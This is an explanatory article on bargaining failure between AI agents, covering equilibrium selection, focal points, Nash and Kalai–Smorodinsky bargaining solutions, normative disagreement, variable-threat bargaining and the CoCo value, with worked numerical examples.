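# Equilibrium selection, threats and bargaining failure between AI agents

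## What does it mean for bargaining to fail and utility to be burned?

Bargaining fails when agents end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than some deal they could have made. For example, two agents, A and B, can divide 10 units if they agree on the shares, and each gets 0 if they don't. Each can also attack the other, in which case the attacker loses 1 unit and the victim loses 4. If they make no deal and both attack, each loses 1 from its own attack and 4 from the other's. Each ends at −5, for a combined total of −10 instead of the 10 they could have shared.

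Strikes, lawsuits that go to trial and wars are often bargaining failures of this kind. Economists have studied bargaining since the nineteenth century. AI researchers began studying bargaining failure in earnest around 2020, anticipating software agents that negotiate, and perhaps make threats, on behalf of people, companies and states.

The numbers in the example are utilities, which measure how good an outcome is by an agent's own preferences. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) derives them from choices among gambles. If A finds 4 units for certain exactly as good as a coin toss between 10 units and nothing, then 4 units lie halfway between nothing and 10 on A's scale. Such a scale has no natural zero or unit, so adding A's utility to B's is generally not meaningful. To allow addition, the example sets each agent's utility equal to the units it holds, which Nash thought a fair approximation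 for money when each further dollar is worth about as much as the last. The total of −10 depends on that simplification, but the claim that both agents would have done better with a deal does not, because it compares outcomes for each agent separately.

Any split of the 10 is a feasible deal, and so is a deal that wastes part of it or awards it by lottery. On a graph with A's utility on one axis and B's on the other, the feasible deals fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The corner at (0, 0) is the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets without a deal. The deals on the sloping side are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other feasible deal makes one agent better off without making the other worse off. Mutual attack lies outside the triangle, below and to the left of the disagreement point.

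| Outcome | A gets | B gets | Total | Burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split that favours B | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Deal that leaves 2 units unused | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| No deal, no attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| No deal, A alone attacks | −1 | −4 | −5 | 15 |
| No deal, both attack | −5 | −5 | −10 | 20 |

The last column shows burned utility, which is the value lost when the agents end at an outcome worse for both than some available deal. If B frightens A into accepting 2 units, the outcome may be unfair to A, but no utility is burned. Utility can be burned even when one agent clearly wins. Suppose B attacks and A then surrenders all 10 units. B ends with 9 and A with −4, but both would have done better with a deal giving A 0.5 and B 9.5.

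The agents' joint loss is easier to measure than each agent's share of it. When talks break down without an attack, they lose 10 units between them. A's share is 5 measured against the even split and 2 measured against the split that favours B. Dividing the loss requires knowing which deal they should have made, which is what they could not agree on.

Usage varies a little. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "conflict" for any Pareto-inefficient outcome among agents whose interests partly clash, which includes an overfished lake as well as a war. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, reserves "bargaining failure" for cases where each actor ends up much worse off than under a negotiated agreement. Mutual attack fits both definitions, while the deal that leaves 2 units unused is a conflict but hardly a bargaining failure.

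A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose talks are over and the only choice left is whether to attack. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back too and −1 by attacking. If B attacks, A gets −4 by holding back and −5 by attacking. Attacking lowers A's payoff by 1 in both cases, and the same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is the one in which neither attacks. An agent can benefit from an attack only through what the other concedes for fear of it, so it is puzzling that any agent would carry one out.

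Nash's 1950 model cannot represent that puzzle. In the case he treated, neither party could affect the other's welfare without the other's consent, so the attack could not occur. He also assumed that two rational people who fully knew each other's preferences would agree, which rules out the breakdown, and he asked only which deal they would reach.

### Temptation and disagreement

The Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known model of failed cooperation, describes a different problem. The table below uses the payoffs from *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), with A's utility first in each cell.

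| Prisoner's Dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by defecting, and B likewise gains 1 whatever A does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both agents prefer mutual cooperation. An arms race is the standard example, since both sides would be better off disarmed but neither wants to disarm while the other builds. The players know what cooperation would involve, so they would know what to write in a contract if a court would enforce it. The outcomes (4, 0) and (0, 4) are also Pareto-efficient, but nobody would propose them as the cooperative solution.

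A bargaining problem is a situation in which several efficient deals exist and the agents prefer different ones. The court is less help here, because the parties must first agree on the contract. The plainest case is Bach or Stravinsky, which Luce and Raiffa introduced in 1957 as Battle of the Sexes, with a prize fight and a ballet in place of the two concerts. Two people want to spend the evening together. A prefers Bach, B prefers Stravinsky, and either would rather hear the wrong composer in company than the right one alone. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, give it these payoffs:

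| Bach or Stravinsky | B goes to Bach | B goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both players are at the same concert, whether Bach or Stravinsky, neither gains by leaving for the other. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and both are Pareto-efficient. The players' problem is choosing between them. In a third equilibrium, each player randomises, choosing their favourite concert with probability 3/5. They then meet only 48 per cent of the time and average 1.2 each, less than the 2 that the less favoured player gets when they meet at either concert. Tossing a coin that both can see would give each 2.5 on average, provided that both agree to follow the result.

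Chicken raises the price of a mismatch. Two drivers head straight for each other, and whoever swerves loses face. These are the payoffs in Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk:

| Chicken | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

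In the two equilibria where nobody randomises, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver wants to be the one who goes straight. Only a crash burns utility. With these numbers there is again an equilibrium in which both randomise: each drives straight one time in ten, and they crash once in a hundred runs. A driver who expects the other to swerve is tempted to go straight, but Chicken still shares with Bach or Stravinsky the feature that matters for bargaining, which is that the players want different equilibria. Talking may not settle the conflict either. A driver can announce an intention to go straight, but *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that the other may feign deafness or disbelief. The division of 10 units has the same structure when both agents insist on more than half and each expects the other to give way.

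Repetition can turn a temptation problem partly into a bargaining problem. The usual remedy for a Prisoner's Dilemma is to play it repeatedly, with each player cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. With the payoffs above, this strategy sustains cooperation as long as each player values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But patient players can sustain other patterns in the same way. A might insist on defecting in every second round while B always cooperates. A would then average 3.5 and B 1.5, which is Pareto-efficient and still better for B than the 1 it would get from permanent mutual defection. Conitzer and Oesterheld stress this drawback of repetition, which introduces so many cooperative equilibria that the players face a new problem of choosing among them.

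Agents can disagree about what counts as cooperation. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that the cooperative action is obvious in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in richer settings an outcome that one agent considers fair may look like exploitation to the other. This can happen even when both agents know all the payoffs.

### Why the question arises for AI agents

Companies already let AI agents negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Consumers may be next. Loupia's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was consulting law firms before launching agents that haggle for users, to learn how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. A Yale analysis, described in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations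 Asks* (2026), had five leading models bargain with one another to see which came out ahead. Bargaining failure entered AI research because of a separate worry, that both sides might come out behind.

For a long time, AI research had little reason to study bargaining failure, because its celebrated results in games were in chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Every outcome of such a game is Pareto-efficient, so no utility can be burned. It also doesn't matter which equilibrium strategy a player picks, because in two-player games of this kind all of them are equally good. Dafoe and colleagues tried to measure the field's slant towards pure conflict with a rough keyword count. Of the citations that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers made to work on multiple agents, about 10 to 15 per cent went to games of pure conflict, compared with 2 per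 cent for economics papers. Yet of the 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

In January 2020, Clifton warned of "cooperation failures" among actors with AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He meant destructive conflict, coercion and social dilemmas that waste value over long periods. He counted threats among the causes of waste because carrying one out usually harms the threatener as well as the victim. He also named three ways AI systems may change strategic interactions: they may be able to make more credible commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and model one another. That December, Dafoe and colleagues set out a programme for a field they called Cooperative AI.

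AI agents act for principals, the people or organisations that deploy them. Much of AI safety concerns whether an agent does what its principal wants, which Dafoe and colleagues call vertical coordination. They distinguish it from horizontal coordination, which is between principals whose interests differ. Success at vertical coordination doesn't ensure success at horizontal coordination. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Bob leaves some of his decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he withdraws from the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business suffers, even though the agent may have served Bob faithfully throughout.

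Torges makes the same point with the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, yet they came close to it. He thinks each would probably have preferred complete surrender to the war they risked. Surrender is also better than war for A in the running example, where A gets 0 by handing over all 10 units and −5 from mutual attack.

Conitzer and Oesterheld show that a small divergence between agents' goals can be enough to produce a bad outcome. In their example, two agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the quality of the whole service is the lower of the two choices. Each agent cares about the quality of the whole but gets a small bonus for choosing the lower number. If both choose 7, each gets a utility of 9, but an agent that switches to 6 while the other stays at 7 gets 10. The same incentive to undercut applies at every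 level above zero, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose zero, which gives each a utility of 2. This is closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma than to a dispute over shares, so it doesn't show anything about bargaining itself. It does show that aligning each agent almost perfectly with human aims doesn't guarantee that the group will be safe.

Software may also be able to make commitments that people can't. People can't reliably forget a secret on request, but Hammond and colleagues note that an AI system could credibly commit to erasing one it has seen. Programs can also, in principle, read one another's code before they bargain. These abilities could make both promises and threats more believable.

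Bargaining may also fail when the parties lack shared customs. People share an evolutionary history and, increasingly, a culture, which Torges thinks makes it easier for them to settle disputes over how to divide things. Two AI systems trained separately by different companies may have less in common to rely on. Hammond and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem with driving. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now an old model, to make way for emergency vehicles by pulling to the right, as in the United States, and another to pull to the left, as in India. Paired in 40 simulated scenes, the two failed to clear a path in 31 (77.5 per cent), while models without the special training failed in 2. The experimenters created the conflict deliberately, so the rate doesn't predict how often such failures would happen on real roads, and better communication should prevent many of them.

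Unlike those drivers, an agent dividing 10 units has a stake in which convention prevails. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the risk that each agent will play its part in an equilibrium that is slightly better for itself than for the others. The resulting combination of strategies may not be an equilibrium.

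## Why are there several stable deals, and why can agents pick different ones?

The simplest model of such a mismatch is the Nash demand game. A and B each demand a share of the 10 units without seeing the other's demand. If the demands total 10 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. If they total more, both get 0. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) modeled the moves of the negotiation itself as a game, and the version Nash published in 1953 ended in a round of this kind.

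Real negotiators usually talk before they commit to a number. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argues that talking may only postpone the demand game. Suppose talks end at midnight and both sides can revise their offers until then. A revision takes time, so there is a last moment at which either side can start one. Neither side can respond to an offer the other makes at that moment, so the final offers are in effect simultaneous. Either side can force this situation by not agreeing earlier.

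The table shows the game when each agent can demand 4, 5 or 6, with A's utility first in each cell.

| Demand game | B demands 4 | B demands 5 | B demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A demands 4** | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **A demands 5** | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **A demands 6** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to demand 6, A's best demand is 4, because demanding more would get it nothing. If B expects A to demand 4, B's best demand is 6 for the same reason. So (4, 6) is an equilibrium, as are (5, 5) and (6, 4) by the same reasoning. If the agents can name any amount, every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10 is an equilibrium, even one that gives A almost nothing. There is also a wasteful equilibrium in which both demand all 10. Each gets 0, but neither can do better by changing only its own demand, because the other's demand leaves nothing.

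Now suppose A expects (6, 4) and B expects (4, 6). Both demand 6 and both get 0, even though each demand was the best reply to what the agent expected. This weakens a standard argument for Nash equilibrium, which *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) sets out. The argument is that a theory that tells every rational player what to do must recommend an equilibrium, since otherwise some player who knew the theory would depart from it. But this requires the theory to recommend only one equilibrium. Agents that know only that they should play some equilibrium can still make incompatible demands.

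There are also equilibria in which the agents randomise. Suppose each demands either 4 or 6, and let q be the probability that B demands 6. If A demands 4, it gets 4 for certain. If A demands 6, it gets 6 with probability 1 − q and otherwise nothing, an average of 6(1 − q). A is willing to randomise only if the two options are equally good, so 6(1 − q) = 4 and q = 1/3. By the same calculation, A also demands 6 with probability 1/3. Demanding 5 would be worse for either agent, since it would succeed two times in three and bring 3.33 on average.

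In this equilibrium each agent expects 4 units, so on average 2 of the 10 units are wasted. With probability 1/9 both agents demand 6, so they clash and lose all 10 units, an average loss of 1.11. With probability 4/9 both demand 4 and leave 2 units unclaimed, an average loss of 0.89. Nearly half of the waste therefore comes from agents asking for too little. Clashes cause much more of the waste when the two demands are further apart. If the agents randomise between 1 and 9, each demands 9 with probability 8/9, so they clash 79 per cent of the time and each expects only 1 unit.

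### Focal points

Schelling tried a version of the demand game on an informal sample of people. Each wrote down a claim to part of $100 without talking to the other player, and 36 out of 40 claimed exactly $50. Any other split would also have been an equilibrium, but an equal split stands out. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point. Each person picks it because they expect the other to expect it.

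A focal point can help players coordinate even when it favours one side. In another of Schelling's games, which has the payoffs of Bach or Stravinsky, A got $3 and B got $2 if both chose heads, and the prizes were reversed if both chose tails. They got nothing if their choices differed, so nobody would have won anything if everyone had held out for $3. Heads is the option people conventionally name first, and 16 of the 22 people in A's position chose it, as did 15 of the 22 in B's. Pairing their answers at random would produce a match about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in the equilibrium where both players randomise.

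The clue can also come from information that doesn't affect the payoffs. Schelling asked two people with incomes of $100 and $150 to share a $25 tax bill by each naming a contribution. If their offers fell short, each had to pay the full $25. This is the demand game again, with a $25 refund to divide, but 12 of 16 people chose contributions in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people chose an equal split instead.

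So focal points can solve the problem when both agents notice the same clue and each trusts the other to notice it. Schelling's samples were small, and he warned that what stands out depends on who the people are. The two copies of GPT-3.5 that learned American and Indian driving rules each had a clear convention, but the conventions were different. An agent may also face several clues at once, as in the tax problem, where both equality and proportionality were available.

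Schelling denied that rationality alone favours the equal split. Suppose two agents both confidently expect to divide $100 as 80 and 20, and do so. Each has correctly predicted the other and done as well as it could given that prediction, so he thought neither had made an error. He saw symmetry as one clue among others, which is strong when nothing else distinguishes the agents but can be outweighed.

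### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten wanted a theory that would select an equilibrium using only the structure of the game, without relying on labels or customs. Their 1988 theory uses two criteria. One is payoff dominance. An equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every agent more. In the demand game, this rules out the equilibrium in which both agents demand all 10. But neither (4, 6) nor (5, 5) payoff-dominates the other, because A prefers one and B prefers the other. In general, no efficient deal payoff-dominates another, since a deal that was worse for both agents would not be efficient.

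Risk dominance compares equilibria by what the agents would lose by departing from each one. With two agents who have two options each, the rule is to multiply the two losses at each equilibrium and choose the equilibrium with the larger product (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*). For example, if the equilibria are (5, 5) and (4, 6), A chooses between 5 and 4, and B between 5 and 6. At (5, 5), A would lose 1 by switching to 4, and B would lose 5 by switching to 6, so the product is 5. At (4, 6), A would lose 4 by switching to 5, and B would lose 1 by switching to 5, so the product is 4. The risk-dominant equilibrium is therefore (5, 5). Intuitively, B has more reason to be cautious, because it risks 5 to gain 1 when it pushes for 6, while A risks only 4 to gain 1 when it pushes for 5.

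If the even split is unavailable, the criterion can't choose between (4, 6) and (6, 4), because both products are 8. In games with more options or more players, there is no simple comparison of products. Kuhn and colleagues note that several extensions of the idea agree on the simplest games but disagree elsewhere, and that it isn't clear Harsanyi and Selten's version is the right one. Harsanyi (1995) later took a different approach in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, proposing to estimate how likely each equilibrium is to emerge and choose the most likely one. This still leaves a problem when two are equally likely.

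People don't reliably follow these criteria either. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports a coordination game in which both criteria favoured one equilibrium, yet only half the subjects chose the strategy that led to it. An agent that followed the criteria would do badly against the other half. Any selection theory helps an agent only if its counterpart uses one that picks the same equilibrium.

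### Nash's smoothing argument

Nash had earlier tried to avoid what he called "troublesome non-uniqueness" by making the cutoff between success and failure gradual. In the original game, demands totalling 10 always succeed, but demands totalling 10.01 always fail. Nash supposed that demands slightly over the limit have some chance of succeeding, which falls quickly as the total rises. The agents might, for example, be slightly unsure how much there is to divide. He then examined how the equilibria change as the chance of success for demands over the limit approaches zero.

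Suppose A demands 6 and B demands 4. An extra 0.1 is a sixtieth of A's share, so A gains by asking for it only if doing so raises the risk of breakdown by less than about 1.7 percentage points. For B, it is a fortieth, so B can accept up to 2.5 points of extra risk. The added risk depends only on the total demanded, so it is the same whichever agent asks for more. If it is 2 points, A does better by asking for less and B by asking for more. Both demands can be optimal only when the shares are equal. As the blur shrinks, the equilibrium approaches (5, 5). For other sets of feasible deals, it approaches the deal that maximises the product of the agents' gains.

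Luce and Raiffa, in their 1957 textbook on game theory, accepted the mathematics but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant". Schelling thought the smoothed game was a useful clue for players who needed one, but that logic didn't oblige them to use it. Duman and Trockel (2020) prove in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* that the result depends on smoothing the game in the same way for both agents. If A's estimate of the risk from any excess demand is one and a half times B's, the pressures balance at (4, 6). Varying this ratio can single out any split that gives both agents something. Nash's argument therefore favours an equal split because it assumes from the start that the agents are treated the same.

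The same deal also follows from a model in which the agents take turns making offers. After each refusal there is a small chance that talks collapse permanently, leaving both with 0. If that chance is 10 per cent, the first agent to make an offer asks for 5.26. The other accepts 4.74 at once, because refusing would give it a 90 per cent chance of getting 5.26 itself, which is also worth 4.74 on average. As the risk of collapse shrinks, the shares approach 5 each. This model describes bargaining more naturally than a blurred limit does, but it assumes that both agents know and accept the rules for taking turns. Kuhn and colleagues see that as the merit of such models, since people can discuss whether the rules are realistic instead of whether the outcome is reasonable.

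### Rules for choosing a deal

Instead of predicting how agents will bargain, one can write down conditions that a good deal should meet and see which deal meets them all. A rule that picks one deal from the feasible ones is a bargaining solution. Nash proposed the best-known one in 1950, and it follows from four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** no other feasible deal is better for both agents.
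- **Symmetry:** if the agents' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the zero or the unit of an agent's utility scale doesn't change the deal.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing deals that the rule didn't pick doesn't change the one it did.

Maximising the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point is the only rule that satisfies all four. In the running example it picks (5, 5), as do most other rules. The rules pick different deals when the agents value things differently.

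Suppose A and B are dividing two assets, X and Y. X is worth 8 to A and 4 to B, while Y is worth 2 to A and 6 to B. They can share an asset or draw lots for it, and each gets 0 without a deal. If B gets both assets, the payoffs to A and B are (0, 10). Giving each agent the asset it values more yields (8, 6), and giving A both yields (10, 0). The efficient deals lie on the two straight lines that join these three points. The Nash solution is (8, 6), which maximizes the product of the two agents' gains at 48.

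Nash's proof, applied to this case, starts by dividing A's utilities by 8 and B's by 6, which scale invariance permits, so that (8, 6) becomes (1, 1). The two utilities in any feasible deal now add up to at most 2, so every deal lies inside a symmetric triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). If the whole triangle were feasible, efficiency and symmetry would require (1, 1). Removing the parts that aren't feasible doesn't remove (1, 1), so by independence it must still be the answer.

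The independence axiom has drawn the most criticism. Suppose a new law bars A from owning any part of Y. The Nash solution stays at (8, 6) because it already gave A no part of Y. But A's best possible outcome has fallen from 10 to 8, and B might reasonably argue that A should now expect less.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that replacing independence, one of Nash's four axioms, with monotonicity leads to a different rule. Roughly, monotonicity means that if new deals raise the most that one agent can get at each level of the other's utility, and the other's best possible outcome stays the same, the first agent shouldn't end up with less. The Nash solution can violate this condition. If the efficient deals ran through (0, 10), (6, 7) and (10, 0), the Nash solution would be (6, 7). If they were extended to run through (8, 6), it would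 be (8, 6). B's share would fall from 7 to 6, even though B could get more at many levels of A's utility and less at none.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. In the two-asset case, each could gain at most 10, so the solution is the efficient deal with equal gains, about (6.67, 6.67). A gets five-sixths of X, and B gets Y and the rest of X. The new law would move this solution to about (5.71, 7.14).

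Stastny and colleagues list two further rules, which assume that the agents' utilities are comparable. The egalitarian solution makes the smaller gain as large as possible, and the utilitarian solution maximises total utility. The table gives the formulas for all four rules, where u is an agent's utility from the deal, d is its utility at the disagreement point, and m is the most it could get from any feasible deal. The last column shows the deal each rule selects, in the original units, if B multiplies all its reported utilities by three.

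| Solution | Rule | Two-asset case | With B's scale tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maximise (uA − dA) × (uB − dB) | (8, 6) | (8, 6) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Efficient deal where (uA − dA)/(mA − dA) = (uB − dB)/(mB − dB) | (6.67, 6.67) | (6.67, 6.67) |
| Egalitarian | Efficient deal that maximises the smaller of uA − dA and uB − dB | (6.67, 6.67) | (9, 3) |
| Utilitarian | Maximise uA + uB | (8, 6) | (0, 10) |

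Rescaling an agent's utilities doesn't change the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. The other two require someone to establish how A's units compare with B's, and an agent that could choose its own scale would have a reason to manipulate it. The utilitarian rule also ignores the disagreement point and may leave one agent with nothing. But an agent that thinks utilities are comparable may see little merit in a scale-invariant rule, because it ignores that comparison.

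### Normative disagreement

Suppose A's developer built A to follow the Nash solution, and B's developer built B to follow Kalai–Smorodinsky. In the two-asset case, A insists on 8 and B insists on 6.67. If A gets 8, B can get at most 6, so the demands are incompatible and both agents get 0. Under B's rule A would have received 6.67, which is 1.33 less than it demanded, and under A's rule B would have received 6, which is 0.67 less than it demanded.

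Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. Both agents want a cooperative deal, and each has a defensible rule for choosing one, but the rules conflict. Not every demand for a larger share rests on a defensible rule. In one of their examples, the two equilibria have payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers the second equilibrium, but it has a lower total, is more unequal and leaves the worse-off player with less. No impartial rule would choose it, so a player that insists on it can't justify that by a different idea of fairness.

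When the agents' positions are symmetric, impartial rules all select the same deal, such as the shared coin toss in Bach or Stravinsky. Normative disagreement therefore requires some asymmetry, which will usually exist when two companies divide contracts, data or territory, because they will seldom value everything alike. The disagreement may also be hard to recognise from outside. A's rule happens to favour A here, and B's rule favours B, so each could easily think the other is being greedy when it is following a principle. A developer could also choose a rule because it tends to favour its own agent.

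In the two-asset case, the agents could compromise by tossing a coin between the two proposed deals, which gives A 7.33 and B 6.33 on average and wastes nothing. But they would have to agree to use the coin and on its odds, which they would also have to bargain over. Schelling took the conflict between Nash's solution and one by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite as a sign that even mathematicians may not agree on which answer is natural. Stastny and colleagues, who also tested the problem on learning agents, suggest training agents to deliberate together about which axioms to accept.

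Agents that use the same rule can still fail to reach a deal if they disagree about the facts it applies to. Suppose A and B both use the Nash solution to divide the original 10 units. B thinks each would get 0 without a deal, so it demands 5. A thinks it would get 2 and B would get 0, so it sets aside 2 for itself, splits the other 8 equally and demands 6. The demands add up to 11, so the deal fails. Agents are especially likely to dispute the disagreement point, which is what each would get without a deal, because they can try to change it. In Nash's 1953 paper, they can do so by making threats.

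## How do threats and counter-threats change a deal?

Nash's 1950 theory took the disagreement point as given. In the 1953 paper the agents choose it themselves, by deciding in advance what each will do if talks fail. Game theorists call this variable-threat bargaining. As Kuhn and colleagues describe it, the model has two stages:

1. Each agent commits to a threat, which is the action it will take if there is no deal. The threat can also be a lottery, such as attacking with probability one half.
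2. Knowing both threats, the agents play the demand game, except that both must carry out their threats if the demands are incompatible.

The model is easiest to solve backwards. Once the agents have fixed their threats, the payoffs from carrying both out become the disagreement point. By Nash's smoothing argument, the agents then settle on the deal that maximises the product of their gains over that point. Each pair of threats therefore leads to a known deal, and each agent chooses its threat for its effect on that deal.

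All these deals are efficient, so a threat that gets A a better deal must get B a worse one. This makes the choice of threats a game of pure conflict, like chess or two-player poker, even though the bargaining as a whole is not. The choice of threats therefore adds no equilibrium selection problem.

### What a threat is worth

The arithmetic is simplest when the agents can transfer utility one for one, for example by paying each other in money that both value at a constant rate. Let T be the largest total they can reach together, and let tA and tB be their payoffs if both carry out their threats. A deal then creates a surplus of T − tA − tB over the disagreement point. The Nash solution splits this surplus equally, so A gets

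tA + (T − tA − tB)/2 = (T + tA − tB)/2

and B gets the rest. A can't change T, so its best threat is the one that makes tA − tB as large as possible. It doesn't matter that the threat would leave A badly off, provided that it would leave B worse off by enough.

Suppose only A can attack, and it threatens to do so. The threat point is (−1, −4) and the surplus is 15. Each agent gains 7.5 over the threat point, so A gets 6.5 and B gets 3.5. The threat has moved 1.5 units from B to A. Because they reach a deal, A does not attack and their total utility does not fall. A threat to attack with probability one half would move only 0.75 units, so A does best to threaten a certain attack.

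More generally, if carrying out a threat would reduce the attacker's payoff by c and the victim's by h, the threat shifts (h − c)/2 units of the deal from the victim to the attacker. A threat that would hurt both sides equally therefore gains the attacker nothing. Defences also change the split. If B could cut the damage from an attack from 4 to 2, its share would rise by 1, even though A was never going to attack.

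If both agents can attack, the deal depends on who threatens. A's share comes first in each cell.

| Resulting deal | B makes no threat | B threatens to attack |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes no threat** | 5, 5 | 3.5, 6.5 |
| **A threatens to attack** | 6.5, 3.5 | 5, 5 |

Each agent gets 1.5 more units by threatening, whatever the other does. Both therefore threaten, the threat point is (−5, −5), and they again divide the units 5 and 5. The threats cancel only because they are equally strong. If B's attack did only 2 units of damage, the threat point would be (−3, −5) and A would get 6.

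Mutual threats leave both agents with the same deal as no threats, so the table only resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma. It becomes a true one if the agents' principals have to pay for the ability to attack. Suppose each principal can buy it for 1 unit. A principal that buys it alone ends up with 5.5 instead of 5, and one that declines while the other buys ends up with 3.5. If both buy, each ends up with 4. Each principal does better by buying whatever the other does, so both buy and waste 2 units in total, even if neither agent attacks.

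### Rarer and worse clashes

Neither agent has gained from the exchange of threats, but failure to reach a deal now destroys 20 units instead of 10. The higher stakes could make failure more or less of a problem, depending on how the agents respond to them.

Suppose that a clash now leads to mutual attack, and that B demands 6 with probability q. A gets 4 for certain by demanding 4, and an average of 6(1 − q) − 5q = 6 − 11q by demanding 6. In the equilibrium where each agent randomises between these demands, the two payoffs are equal, so q = 2/11.

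| Randomising between 4 and 6 | Clash leaves each at 0 | Clash leaves each at −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an agent demands 6 | 33.3% | 18.2% |
| Chance of a clash | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| Units lost in a clash | 10 | 20 |
| Average loss from clashes | 1.11 | 0.66 |
| Average loss from unclaimed units | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| Average payoff to each agent | 4 | 4 |

Clashes become rarer but more damaging. Each agent still gets 4 on average, because the cautious demand guarantees that much, but more of the waste now comes from both agents asking for too little. A more destructive attack would reduce the average loss from clashes further. If each agent lost 100 in a clash, they would clash about once in 2,800 encounters, for an average combined loss of 0.07 per encounter.

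This is the usual argument for deterrence, and it depends on the agents adjusting their demands by exactly the right amount. If they still demanded 6 a third of the time, as they did before the threats, they would clash just as often and lose an average of 2.22 units, twice as much as before. The argument also doesn't apply to agents that expect different deals rather than randomising. If A confidently expects (6, 4) and B confidently expects (4, 6), the threats raise the loss from 10 to 20 without preventing the clash.

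Threats also give the agents something else to disagree about. Suppose A thinks B's threat is a bluff. A then takes the threat point to be (−1, −4) and demands 6.5. B knows its threat is real and demands 5. The demands add up to 11.5, so the deal fails and each agent ends at −5. Nash's model excludes this case because both agents know both threats, and know that they are binding, before they make their demands.

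### The CoCo value

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives another way to read the formula for A's share. It splits any two-player game into a purely cooperative game, in which each player receives half the sum of the original payoffs, and a purely competitive game, in which each player receives half the amount by which its original payoff exceeds the other's. The two parts add up to the original payoffs, since (uA + uB)/2 + (uA − uB)/2 = uA.

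Each part is easy to solve alone. In the cooperative game the players simply choose the outcome with the highest total. In the competitive game each has a minimax value, which is the best result it can guarantee against an opponent who is trying to hold it down. The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, is the sum of the two:

CoCo value for A = maximum of (uA + uB)/2 + minimax value of (uA − uB)/2

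In the Kalais' example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. If they compete, both go to the beach, where vendor 1 earns $300 and vendor 2 earns $100. Their highest joint earnings are $680, with vendor 1 alone at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport. The CoCo value splits this total equally, $340 each, then adds half of vendor 1's $200 lead under competition to vendor 1's share and subtracts the same amount from vendor 2's, which gives $440 and $240. To reach these values, vendor 1 takes the beach, earns $600 and pays vendor 2 $160 a day to stay at the airport, under the threat of ordinary competition at the beach.

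The same method works for A and B:

| Outcome | A gets | B gets | Half the sum | Half of A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| No deal, no attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No deal, A alone attacks | −1 | −4 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| No deal, B alone attacks | −4 | −1 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| No deal, both attack | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

The highest value in the column for half the sum is 5. If only A can attack, it can guarantee itself a half-lead of 1.5 by attacking, so its CoCo value is 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 and B's is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. If both can attack, both do so in the competitive game, so the half-lead is 0 and each gets 5. Nash's model gives the same deals.

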